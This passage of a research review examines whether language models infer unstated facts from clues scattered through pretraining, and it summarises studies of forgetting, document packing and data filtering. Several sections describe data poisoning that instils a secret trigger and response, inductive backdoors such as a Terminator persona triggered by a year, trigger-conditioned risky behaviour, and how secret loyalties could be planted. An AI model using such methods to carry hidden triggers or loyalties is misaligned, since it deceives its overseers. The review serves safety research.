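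The improvement since GPT-4 makes it harder to argue that models cannot combine facts learned in pretraining. But many documents state the facts these models combined, such as atomic numbers and the winners of Nobel prizes, so the models did not have to infer any of them from fragments of evidence.

Models seem to have more trouble combining facts that appeared less often in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni et al., 2024) found that models fine-tuned on invented facts failed to combine two of them, but could succeed when one of the two was a real fact. This could mean that pretraining stores facts in a more usable form than fine-tuning does, in which case the small fine-tuning experiments understate what is possible at scale. It could equally mean that models combine facts well only when those facts appeared many times in training. Greenblatt's results are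 mixed on whether familiarity helps. With a set of better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

### A secret that no document contained

Among the results supporting this case, a data-poisoning experiment used the smallest share of the training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) altered fewer than 0.005% of the training tokens and pretrained language models from scratch. The models learned to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although the secret never appeared in the corpus.

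That share is at most 200 times the share of the City 50337 fragments in a trillion tokens, far closer than in the grammar experiment. But the researchers used numerical optimisation to craft the altered text so that training on it would instil the secret. The result shows that pretraining can teach a model something that no document contains, but not that a model can work out a fact from what the documents mean.

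### Weak clues in enormous numbers

Seasons, geography and grammar leave traces almost everywhere in ordinary text. A place name that appeared once in every ten million tokens would occur 200,000 times in the two trillion tokens of Llama-2's training data. City 50337 had 5,045 fragments, and many latents that matter in practice would have far fewer. The natural examples show that each clue can be very weak and can appear in a document about something else, but they don't show that a few clues are enough.

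They also don't test whether the model forgets clues between widely spaced exposures, which is what sceptics worry about most. Seasonal words appear in almost every batch, so the model never has to retain one clue through many steps of unrelated text.

The maps are worse where the clues are probably fewer. For places within New York City, Gurnee and Tegmark's best R² was only 0.36, which they had expected because most of the places are obscure (locating a school within one city also takes more precision than locating a city in the world). The Pythia models, which trained on 300 billion tokens, had much worse maps than the Llama models, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the size of the corpus explains the difference. If so, the number of clues would seem to matter more than their share of the corpus, since a larger sample of similar text contains more clues but about the same share of them.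 The two families differ in other ways, though, and poisoning experiments that fix the number of poisoned documents while the corpus grows are a more direct test.

A defender can still reply that a model doesn't have to learn a rare latent from nothing. Once vast numbers of clues have built the map, a few more might be enough to attach a new name to a point on it. That is why the latent needed only 20 bits in the calculation for City 50337. If this reply is right, dilution should do less harm to a latent that fits something the model already knows well, such as the identity of a famous city, than to an arbitrary one, such as the hidden bits in Parity Learning. But the map would have to be accurate around the relevant point. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul even with concentrated evidence.

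## The case that dilution defeats inference

Even a model with a good internal map can't place City 50337 if it doesn't retain the clues about the city. *Connecting the Dots* cautions that irrelevant documents could make the inference harder, but it doesn't explain how. There are at least three possibilities. The model could forget each clue before it sees the next. The unrelated text could rule out a shortcut that produced many of the fine-tuning results. Or the clues could be less useful because the model never processes two of them together.

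### What remains after one exposure

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured forgetting directly. They resumed pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo, a forerunner of Olmo 3, on the original data, but every 100 steps they replaced part of the batch with passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. GPT-4 wrote the 120 passages. The researchers inserted some ten times in the same words, some ten times in different words, and some only once. They then continued pretraining as normal.

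The researchers tracked the log-probability the model gave to the correct ending of each of 15 test sentences per passage. Five sentences came straight from the passage (memorisation), five reworded those sentences (paraphrase), and five supposedly required facts from several parts of the passage (composition).

Each exposure raised the log-probability almost immediately, but it then began to fall. The gain was largest for memorisation, smaller for paraphrase and smallest for composition. A model with 7 billion weights gained more per exposure than one with 1 billion. But a model that had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one that had trained on 170 billion, so models probably don't get better at absorbing rare clues as pretraining goes on.

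To describe forgetting, Chang and colleagues measured R(*t*), the fraction of the total gain that remained *t* steps after the peak that followed the last exposure. It fell in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of time:

R(*t*₁) − R(*t*₂) ≈ *a* × log(*t*₂ ÷ *t*₁)

On this curve, the model loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. A larger *a* means faster forgetting. The table gives *a* for the larger model at three points in pretraining.

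| Wording of the ten exposures | Test | After 170 billion tokens | After 500 billion | After 1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Memorisation | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Identical | Paraphrase | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Identical | Composition | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Varied | Memorisation | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Varied | Paraphrase | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Varied | Composition | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

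Varied wording slowed forgetting in seven of the nine comparisons. This should help models retain natural clues, which rarely repeat each other word for word. With identical wording, forgetting was slower at the last of the three points, but only because developers lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) late in pretraining. When the researchers held the learning rate constant, the difference disappeared.

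The straight line eventually reaches zero, so Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold", an interval between exposures long enough for the whole gain to disappear before the next one. A model would never learn a fact that appeared less often than that, however long pretraining lasted. They suggest this explains why models know so little about obscure subjects. The threshold is an extrapolation, though, and they expect its true value to vary with factors such as the number of related facts in the data.

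This is the best evidence for the sceptics' main worry, but it doesn't clearly favour them. The gains still built up over ten exposures spaced 100 steps apart, which is longer than the 50 steps between clues in a trillion-token run but shorter than the 280 in Olmo 3's corpus. Intervals of about this length evidently don't stop a model from accumulating facts its training data states.

Clues to an unstated fact, such as a single distance, are much weaker than these passages, for which GPT-4 was told to write more than 20 sentences on one subject. The composition test was also easy, because all the facts for a question came from one passage. One of the published examples just rewords a single sentence about the pace of Martian democratic reform. The study never required the model to combine two documents about different things. The researchers also didn't check whether the higher log-probabilities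 led the model to give the right answer when asked.

They also tried cutting the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128. Each exposure had a larger effect, but the model forgot faster, and the projected point of complete loss came dozens of times sooner, measured in tokens. If forgetting depended only on the number of steps, that point would have come 16 times sooner, so each step probably also caused more forgetting. Large batches therefore seem to help the model retain what it learned from earlier clues, which the arithmetic on shares and gaps doesn't account for.

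### A toy model of accumulation

A simple model shows why the gap could matter more than the count. It is an illustration that nobody has fitted to data. Suppose that each fragment adds an amount *d* to the strength of what the model has learned about a latent, and that unrelated training then shrinks this strength exponentially with time constant *T*, so that 37% remains after *T* steps. If a fragment arrives every *G* steps, the strength just after each new one approaches

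*d* × (1 + e^(−*G*/*T*) + e^(−2*G*/*T*) + …) = *d* ÷ (1 − e^(−*G*/*T*))

With a gap of 50 steps and a time constant of 500, this comes to about 10.5*d*. With a time constant of 10, it is about *d*, because almost nothing remains of one fragment when the next arrives. The same formula gives these ceilings for the gaps worked out earlier for City 50337:

| Setting | Gap | Ceiling if *T* = 10 | Ceiling if *T* = 500 |
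|---|---|---|---|
| Midtraining, 100 billion tokens | 9 steps | 1.7*d* | 56*d* |
| Pretraining, 1 trillion tokens | 50 steps | 1.0*d* | 10.5*d* |
| Pretraining, 5.93 trillion tokens | 280 steps | 1.0*d* | 2.3*d* |

The number of fragments hardly matters in this model. With a 50-step gap and a time constant of 500, the strength reaches 90% of its ceiling after about 23 fragments, and the other 5,000 only maintain it. Doubling both the corpus and the number of fragments would not raise the ceiling, because the gap would stay the same. This contradicts the view that fragments add up no matter how much unrelated text lies between them.

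Whether a ceiling of 10.5*d* is enough depends on *d*, which nobody has measured for clues to an unstated fact. The compression argument gives a loose comparison. By that estimate, the model would need to retain roughly four distances at once before the identity of City 50337 became the shorter explanation for them. Four is well below a ceiling of 10.5 fragments but above a ceiling of 2.3.

Real forgetting differs from the toy model in ways that mostly help the case for inference. An exponential curve with a time constant of 500 has lost more than 99.99% of a fragment's effect after 5,000 steps. The curves that Chang and colleagues measured drop quickly at first and then flatten out, so old fragments keep contributing for much longer. Suppose that each fragment's effect follows such a curve, that the effects simply add up, and that each reaches zero after τ steps. If τ is much longer than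 the gap, the ceiling is then roughly

*d* × *a* × τ ÷ *G*

with *a* in natural logarithms. Taking invented values of 0.1 for *a* and 100,000 steps for τ, a 50-step gap gives a ceiling of about 200*d*, and it would take thousands of fragments to get close to it. The count matters again here, at least up to the point where the oldest fragments have faded completely.

Neither version allows for interaction between fragments. A model that has partly identified the city might learn more from the next distance, so *d* would grow with each exposure. Or it might learn less, because it would already predict that distance fairly well. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the first exposure to a passage had the largest effect.

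### Hundreds of statements for one fact

A language model may need to see a fact many times to learn it, even when documents state it outright. Yang, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, say a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied statements of each fact. If that's right, facts that documents only imply should need at least as many appearances, and most such facts in a real corpus would probably not appear that often.

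One experiment started with 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. Further pretraining on such texts alone does little, because each fact appears only once or a few times. The researchers had GPT-4 list the people, things and ideas in each text, then write about how pairs and triplets of them were related. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original. After training on them, Llama 3 8B could answer questions about the books without seeing them, and it improved 80% as much as it did when given the source texts. Training on repeated rewordings of the originals worked much less well.

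A sceptic can point out that GPT-4 made the connections with the source text in its prompt and wrote them all down, so the smaller model didn't have to work them out from the books. But accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens, which shows no sign of a threshold below which a model learns nothing. The benefit of variety also supports the view that models can infer facts from diluted evidence, because natural clues vary far more than paraphrases do.

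### The shortcut that unrelated text would penalise

A model might also succeed in fine-tuning by a method that wouldn't work in pretraining. Wang and colleagues traced many fine-tuning results to one fixed vector, partly by testing the models on text unrelated to the task. They gave each fine-tuned model a training example and a description of the Battle of Trafalgar, and compared what the newly trained weights added to its internal activity at the last 20 tokens of each. The additions lay along almost the same line for both texts (a "Tokyo" direction, for example), though they could differ in size and sign.

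To test this explanation, the researchers extracted the vector, removed the trained weights and added the vector back at every token. In some layers, this was enough for the model to identify the function 3*x* + 2, although less reliably than with the trained weights. For the model trained to make safe choices, the words most closely associated with the vector included "lowering" and "cautious".

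A constant push towards one concept does no harm when every training document is about that concept. In a pretraining corpus, it would also affect recipes, court judgments and computer code, and mostly make the model worse at predicting them. Identifying City 50337 improves the prediction of each distance by about 5.5 bits, but in a trillion-token corpus, a fragment appears only once every 198 million tokens. If the push worsens the prediction of an ordinary token by more than 5.5 ÷ 198,000,000, or about 0.00000003 bits, it makes the model's predictions worse overall, and training would remove it.

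The model would instead have to learn a conditional rule that links "City 50337" to Paris and does nothing when the name is absent. Such a rule is harder to learn from scratch, but possible. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained vectors directly rather than extracting them. For cities and functions, they added the vector only at the tokens of the code name, and the models could still answer questions about the hidden concept. Treutlein's models must also have learned conditional rules, because they handled five cities or 19 functions at once, and a single constant vector can't represent all of them.

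Training on text that never mentions the code name also does little to directly change a link that is active only when the name appears. It can still have some effect, because the model uses the same weights for all text and pieces of "50337" appear in other numbers. But losing the shortcut should harm latents with a distinctive name less than those without one. A general disposition has no such name, and neither did the pair of functions in Mixture of Functions, where results were poor even without unrelated data. If this is right, emergent misalignment, which is a general disposition, should be especially easy to dilute.

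In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, which may be relevant here, models learned a conditional rule but couldn't report it. Wang and colleagues trained the models to choose riskily when a trigger was present and safely otherwise. The models learned to do this almost perfectly, but when asked whether they had such a trigger, they did worse than the original model. The paper that introduced the task reported better results, so the failure may reflect a weakness of the particular model or training method.

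Wang and colleagues also tentatively suggest that these inferences work because the original model already represents the concept and fine-tuning only has to find it. If so, clues that arrive early in pretraining may contribute little, because a model can't link City 50337 to Paris before it has learned much about Paris, and by then the early clues may have faded. Chang and colleagues saw something similar for stated facts. Their 1-billion-weight model learned much less stably at the earliest of the three points they tested, and they suggest that models may need a certain amount of pretraining before they can pick up facts reliably.

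### Clues that never share a context

A language model processes text in sequences of limited length and can relate each token directly to earlier ones in the same sequence. Training programs usually pack several documents into each sequence to avoid wasting space. If two clues share a sequence, the model can use the first to help predict the second. Otherwise, the first can help only through the weight changes from training on it.

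With random packing, clues to a rare latent would almost never meet. A trillion tokens make about 244 million sequences of 4,096 tokens. If 5,045 fragments fall among them at random, the expected number of pairs that share a sequence is

(5,045 × 5,044 ÷ 2) ÷ 244,000,000 ≈ 0.05

So there is about a 5% chance that it happens even once in the whole run.

Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, tested how much this separation matters. They continued pretraining small open models on Wikipedia articles from two question sets, in which each question needs facts from more than one article. In some runs, each article had its own training sequence. In others, they packed together articles from the list supplied with a question, which included irrelevant ones. They then trained each model to answer by first writing out the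 relevant articles from memory, so part of the reasoning was explicit.

These are the accuracies for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on one of the question sets:

| Arrangement of the articles | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One per sequence | 58.6% |
| Two per sequence | 63.7% |
| Four per sequence | 64.6% |
| Eight per sequence | 62.1% |
| Ten per sequence | 57.7% |
| Two per sequence, with no attention between them | 61.2% |
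| Two per sequence, with the same partner on every pass | 57.0% |

Packing related articles into the same sequence helped, up to a point. On the other question set, six articles per sequence raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 62% to 79%. Most of the benefit depended on the model relating one article to another. When the researchers blocked this, the gain for Gemma fell from 5.1 percentage points to 2.5, and with a larger batch it fell to 0.2. Putting more articles in each batch but in separate sequences didn't produce the same benefit either.

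Varying which articles appeared together was just as important. Models that saw the same pairs on every pass did slightly worse than models that saw each article alone, perhaps because they had trouble recalling an article outside its usual context. Pretraining likely meets neither condition, since related documents rarely appear in the same sequence and most documents aren't repeated often enough to appear alongside many different ones.

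Models can still combine facts they see separately. Gemma answered 59% of the questions after seeing each article on its own, and the models in the original city experiment combined distances that were each presented as a separate example. The packing results are about recalling and joining stated facts, so they don't measure how much harder separation makes it to infer an unstated one. But they suggest that separation hurts performance, which could matter more when the clues are also weak and far apart.

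*Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a method at much larger scale. It starts from the premise that standard pretraining misses links between documents, such as the link between a research paper and code that implements it. Standard pretraining maximises the sum of the log-probabilities of individual documents, as if each were an independent sample. The method adds a step in which the model uses one document to predict another.

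The researchers first searched the corpus for pairs of similar documents. They then trained the model to write the second document of each pair from the first, and used it to generate a large amount of new text from the original corpus. Finally, they pretrained a new model on the real and synthetic text together. They used no stronger model, so all the information came from the original corpus.

They explain the idea in terms of a hidden concept *c* behind each document *d*. Ordinary pretraining learns how likely a document is, averaged over all concepts:

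P(*d*) = Σ P(*d* | *c*) × P(*c*)

The additional step learns how likely the second document is, given the first:

P(*d*₂ | *d*₁) = Σ P(*d*₂ | *c*) × P(*c* | *d*₁)

The last term requires the model to infer the concept from the first document, but nothing in the ordinary objective requires that inference across documents.

For a model with 3 billion weights trained on 200 billion tokens, the method raised average accuracy on question-answering tests from 47.7% to 50.0%. The comparison model trained on the same 10 billion tokens of real text 20 times. Another model, trained on 200 billion tokens of fresh text, reached 53.2%, so the synthetic documents provided 42% of the benefit of having 20 times as much data. At a trillion tokens the improvement was smaller, from 55.4% to 56.2%, which was 48% of the gain from having more data.

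The gain from training on text generated from the same documents is some evidence that ordinary pretraining leaves connections between them unused. If pretraining had already extracted everything the documents jointly imply, the generated text should have added nothing. But some of the gain may come from training on varied text instead of repeated text, and a comparison against plain repetition can't separate that effect from the effect of the connections. The shared concepts the researchers identified were also broad topics, such as the causes and treatment of swollen eyes, and a model that links documents by topic isn't necessarily inferring an unstated fact.

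The mathematical argument also proves less than it may seem to. Ordinary pretraining scores documents separately, but all of them adjust the same weights, which is how the fine-tuned models combined separate distances. The argument does show that training rewards the model for making a connection only when that helps to predict some later document, and there are few such documents for a rare latent.

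### Do models rebuild what a filter removes?

Attempts to filter hazardous material out of pretraining data are a rough natural test of whether models can infer the removed knowledge from the hints that remain.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data and others on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. As a proxy for dangerous knowledge, they tested the models on closely related but harmless biology, using questions from a public benchmark.

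The filtered models scored no better than chance when they rated each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. When they could see the alternatives, they still did worse than the unfiltered model. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The filtered models could also answer similar questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, so they could understand the material but seem not to have known it.

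The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge far better than models that had received only the usual protections after pretraining. The researchers tried to restore it with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 305 million tokens of scientific text close to the filtered material. If the filtered models had pieced the knowledge together during pretraining and merely failed to express it, this training would probably have brought it out sooner. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't improve their scores on the biology questions at all.

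The models do not appear to have reconstructed what the filter removed, but the filter also removed many hints. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little. Their stricter filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a long list, removing 8.4% of the documents in the main pretraining corpus and 9.4% of those in the final stage. It would often have removed descriptions of standard laboratory protocols, the kind of implicit evidence that Treutlein and colleagues had in mind.

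The weaker version is a slightly better test because it kept some of these documents. In the final 50 billion tokens, a second filter restored documents that contained the listed terms but that it judged harmless. This roughly halved the proportion removed at that stage, to 5%, and the filter still worked. But both versions used the strict rule for the first 500 billion tokens, so even the weaker version included relevant but harmless documents only near the end.

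The models may also have been too weak to make the inference under any conditions. O'Brien and colleagues stopped scaling up once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the full benchmark, where guessing scores 25% and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. A model that struggles to learn these facts from documents that state them is unlikely to infer them from indirect evidence. Some of the questions are also about particular experimental findings, which even an expert couldn't deduce from general biology, so a wrong answer to one of them isn't necessarily a failure of inference.

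## The view that pretraining prepares what later training brings out

A model that shows no sign of an inference after pretraining may still have learned something that makes the inference easy later. On the intermediate view, a model gains knowledge and associations from evidence diluted across its pretraining data, and a small, concentrated stage of further training turns them into a conclusion or a disposition.

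The best-developed version of this view is Marks and colleagues' account of character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains why pretraining might teach a model to simulate many characters. A speaker's traits, values and style persist across documents, so a model that works out who is speaking can predict the text better. On this hypothesis, later training assembles the assistant from pieces of many speakers' personas, and the assistant inherits the values in those pieces.

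The same reasoning applies to secret loyalties. Reading about loyal agents doesn't make a model loyal, so poisoned pretraining text probably can't create a secret loyalty by itself. But a model that already knows a lot about a person or organisation, and about how loyal agents behave, might need fewer and less conspicuous examples in later training to become loyal. Someone who inspected only the later data could then underestimate its effect. For a famous person, ordinary web text already supplies much of the background knowledge. Nobody seems to have measured how much data either stage would need.

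Pretraining might supply only the concepts, while the clues to the unstated fact arrive together in later training. Or the clues might be scattered through pretraining, and the model might combine them then, with the result not appearing until later training brings it out. Only in the second case would the model have inferred the fact from diluted evidence.

### Traits that form early

There is good evidence that pretraining supplies the concepts. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for four traits (evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour) at 17 points in the pretraining of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model. At each point, they had the model write text expressing each trait and text expressing its opposite. The trait's "persona vector" was the difference in the model's average internal activity between the two. Adding this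 vector to the model's internal activity as it wrote made the trait stronger.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining (about 13 billion tokens). Vectors from early in pretraining also worked on the finished chat model, although the earliest ones pointed in a different direction from the final ones (their cosine similarity was about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction). Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that later training "elicits rather than installs" personas.

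These traits are hardly diluted, though. The researchers describe evil as simple and ubiquitous online, and its vector reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. A disposition that only a few thousand documents imply might never form a usable vector. The researchers also added the vectors by hand, which shows that the chat model responds to them but not that its later training used them.

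### Old bird names and ninety harmless facts

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century in conversations unrelated to birds, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

Another dataset contained 90 attributes that match Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each was harmless and none was unique to him, but the fine-tuned model adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned. In a third experiment, the researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told the year was 1984, the model adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in the first film. The researchers call this an inductive backdoor, because the model learns both the trigger and the response by generalising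 rather than by memorising examples of them.

Effects like these are easy to produce but hard to predict. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports thousands of ordinary-looking fine-tuning sets that change a model's behaviour outside the subject of the training data. Machine-learning researchers who read some of these sets predicted the change correctly in only 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing.

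Bird names contain no information about the telegraph, so the model must have learned about the 19th century in pretraining. In that sense, the results fit the intermediate view very well. But the clues that pointed to the 19th century were all in the fine-tuning data.

Pretraining is arguably already a diluted version of the bird experiment. Pretraining corpora almost certainly include old books about birds, yet pretrained models don't behave as if it were 1880. They learn that old bird names appear in old books, which helps them predict those books and needn't affect anything else. The experiment's fine-tuning removed that context and trained the model to use the old names itself.

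The 90 attributes have a similar problem. In fine-tuning, the model gives all the answers, so they all describe one speaker. If the same answers were scattered across a trillion tokens and came from different people, nothing would show that they belonged together. Dilution may therefore change what the evidence for a disposition is about, as well as weaken it. This is less of a problem for a latent with its own name, such as City 50337, because the name still links the scattered evidence.

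### Recognising a concept and constructing one

The intermediate view depends on a distinction between two kinds of inference. A model recognises a latent when it has already learned the concept from abundant text and uses the fragments only to identify it. It constructs a latent when no concept it has learned fits and it has to build one from the fragments.

A prompting experiment shows how much recognition can depend on familiarity. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B biographical questions and answers that suggested a historical character without naming the character. They asked the model about its own name, era and occupation, among other things, and counted the answers that fitted the character.

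| Facts in the prompt | Answers that fitted the character |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3% |
| 6 | 10.4% |
| 10 | 25.1% |
| 20 | 46.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% |

The averages hide a sharp split. The model adopted the more famous characters 80–100% of the time and the more obscure ones never.

A lack of information probably doesn't explain the failures. Suppose that a model knows of 100,000 people and that each fact fits 30% of them, independently of the other facts. After ten facts, the expected number of wrong candidates left is

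100,000 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.6

and after 32 facts it is practically zero. Real facts overlap, so the true number needed would be higher, but 32 should often be enough to single out an obscure person too. The likelier problem is that the model's concept of that person was too thin to match. Five of the 15 characters were generic types, such as a Victorian spiritualist, which may account for some of the zeros because there was no particular person to recognise. And since the facts were in the prompt, the experiment is only an analogy for learning from training data.

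City 50337 is mostly a case of recognition. GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris was, what country it was in and what people ate there, so it only had to learn that the code name referred to Paris. It also mistook Ankara for the more famous Istanbul, which fits this reading.

Pretraining helps less with Parity Learning, since nothing in it makes one set of eight random bits more plausible than another. The same is true of the random preferences that Plunkett and colleagues gave to characters such as Macbeth. Models had some success with both, so they can construct a latent when the evidence is concentrated. But the famous-city result, which people usually cite, is a poor guide to how well they would do this from diluted evidence.

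The distinction affects which risks seem most realistic. A model could recognise a notorious person from a few clues because it has read so much about him. But if developers have deleted a hazardous laboratory step from the corpus, the model might know every ingredient and still have no concept of the combination, so it would have to construct one.

### Descriptions first, examples second

*Out-of-Context Abduction* comes closest to a direct test of the two-stage argument. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers about each of three invented chatbots. "Pangolin" always replies in German, "Albatross" gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and "Axolotl" uses words that begin with vowels. The data described these behaviours but contained no examples of them.

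They then trained the model to behave like Axolotl in seven rounds of 50 examples, without using the name. In the first round, 30–40% of the words in each example began with a vowel, and by the last round over 90% did. The model that had read the descriptions averaged 50% vowel-initial words after four rounds, while a model that had not read them took seven. Reading the descriptions therefore reduced the number of examples needed from 350 to 200, the kind of reduction the intermediate view predicts.

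The model also became more likely to say that it was Axolotl, but this peaked after two rounds, and by the sixth it gave the name less often than it had before the examples began. The researchers aren't sure whether it had forgotten the descriptions. If it had, 300 examples were enough to make it forget facts that hundreds of documents had stated outright, which suggests that clues scattered through pretraining could be lost too.

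The effect was also inconsistent. In a separate test, with examples in the prompt instead of the training data, GPT-4o gave the name Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any German replies and at least 84% of the time afterwards. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini identified none. The first stage was hardly like pretraining, because it consisted of explicit statements and came immediately before the second. The paper lists this recency as a limitation.

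### Knowing a fact and being able to build on it

If later training builds on what a model learned in pretraining, we want to know which of that knowledge it can use. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) starts with a case much like inference from scattered evidence. A corpus includes the facts that Mary grew up in France, went to French schools and wrote books in French, but not what her native language is. A good model should still assume that it is French.

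They tested this in fine-tuning, not pretraining, by giving new labels to groupings that models already knew. For example, they assigned each continent a random animal, so that every place in Europe was labeled "crab" and every place in Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned a model on the labels for some of the places, without mentioning continents, and asked it to label the rest. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris can answer "crab" for Munich only if it uses the fact that both are in Europe.

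Before fine-tuning, the researchers also measured how easily a linear probe could read the original answer from the model's internal activity. They compressed the activity at each subject's name to 16 numbers, fitted the probe to them and scored it on subjects it hadn't seen. Across 70 relations, this score correlated with the model's accuracy on the held-out subjects after fine-tuning, with a coefficient of 0.87 to 0.92 depending on which of 11 models they used.

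The model's recall of the original fact was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. A model can therefore recall a fact and still be unable to build on it. The link with linear readability also held, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.82, when the researchers controlled for recall, the numbers of subjects and answers, and how often the subjects appear in a large pretraining corpus.

The errors also support this view. When a fine-tuned model gave the wrong animal, the researchers translated it into the continent it stood for. The probe's three top answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. The original model's three top answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

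This complicates the idea that abundant text alone makes a concept usable, since the form in which a model stores the concept seems to matter too. But the researchers counted how often each subject's name appears, not how often it appears with its answer, so they haven't ruled out frequency as the underlying cause. They also didn't change how readable a relation was to see whether generalisation followed.

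Their result is also mainly about recognition. The model already had the concept "Europe" and had to attach a label to it. That took as few as four places per label, far fewer than the thousands of fragments for City 50337. But the training was very concentrated. Every document was about the same relation, and with four wordings and 20 passes over the data, even four places gave the model 320 exposures to a label.

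### Learning a preference from body language

Some fine-tuning results are harder to explain by saying that fine-tuning selects a character the model already has. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the open model Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 short stories in which one person helps another with a task. In one version, the helper's body language suggested that they liked spreadsheets and disliked giving emotional support. In another, it suggested the reverse. The helpers never stated these preferences, and they gave good advice whether or not they seemed to like the task. Two other models checked the stories, and the researchers removed any that stated the preference.

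They then asked the model to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. It chose the spreadsheet task 66% of the time after the stories that implied a liking for spreadsheets, 43% after neutral stories, and 16% after the stories that implied a dislike. The preference also spread to logic puzzles, which appeared in none of the stories. This is inductive OOCR about a disposition, and the evidence is subtler than in most of the other experiments.

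A further experiment used habits that no pretraining text could have linked to a type of person. Helpful characters started talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. The fine-tuned model adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When the model was prompted to be dismissive, the pattern reversed.

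The model must have formed the link between helpfulness and bees during fine-tuning, but it attached that link to a type of character it already knew. It had also learned the dismissive characters' habit, which stayed mostly hidden until a prompt brought it out. *Story Imprinting* suggests that its results may conflict with Marks and colleagues' account, because all the characters were human and the assistant still took on their traits. The hidden habit matters more for dilution, because it shows that a test of a model's default behaviour can miss something the model has learned. However, the model learned both habits in just 250 steps, from stories written to contain them.

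### A role or a belief

The behavior that later training brings out can also be shallower than it appears. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of each historical character. With a prompt that set out the role, the model answered in character 98% of the time. But when they challenged it on false beliefs from the character's era, it stood by those beliefs only 14% of the time. Its internal activity also changed little. On a scale where statements the model treats as false typically score 0 and those it treats as true typically score 1, the era's false beliefs rose by 0.05.

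Emergent misalignment had a deeper effect. False statements about historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the same scale, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two sets of claims differed, but it gives a reason not to assume that pretraining prepared every persona that appears after fine-tuning.

### Joining clues out of sight

The bird names, the vowel-heavy replies and the body language all came in short runs of fine-tuning rather than being scattered through pretraining, so these experiments can't show that a model had already combined diluted clues before fine-tuning began. An experiment could show that only if its later training contained no evidence about the unstated fact.

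The nearest example comes from Plunkett and colleagues, who had their models practice reporting characters' preferences. This improved the models' answers even about characters the practice didn't cover, but the models had inferred those preferences from concentrated data.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* went through full-scale pretraining, but further training on related text didn't quickly bring out the missing biology. This is evidence against the idea that models infer unstated facts during pretraining without showing it, at least for small models whose data also lacked many of the hints.

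Pretraining could also combine the clues only partly. If diluted clues had narrowed the location of City 50337 from a million places to 10,000, they would have supplied 6.6 of the 20 bits needed, slightly more than the 5.5 that one distance supplies. An ideal learner would then need about three more distances instead of four. That difference would be too small to detect in an experiment whose second stage used thousands of fragments.

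## Does the number of fragments matter, or their share?

The three views differ on what should happen when someone adds a large amount of unrelated text to a training set from which a model can make an inference. If only the number of fragments matters, the model should still make the inference. If their share of the training set matters too, the inference should weaken and then disappear. The intermediate view allows a mixed result, in which the model behaves normally but its internal activity has changed.

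If the number of fragments matters, a developer gains no protection by adding clean data. A larger web crawl would let the model infer more, because it brings in more natural clues to any given fact, and an attacker would need no more documents than before. If their share matters, a trillion-token corpus is hard to poison, since an attacker who needed 1% of it would have to plant 10 billion tokens. And a larger crawl wouldn't let the model infer more, because the clues would grow in proportion to the other text.

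The number of fragments must matter to some extent because, as the Coins task showed, no learner can reliably judge a coin's bias from too few flips, however large their share of the training data. The dispute is over whether share also matters once there are enough fragments.

### 250 poisoned documents at every size

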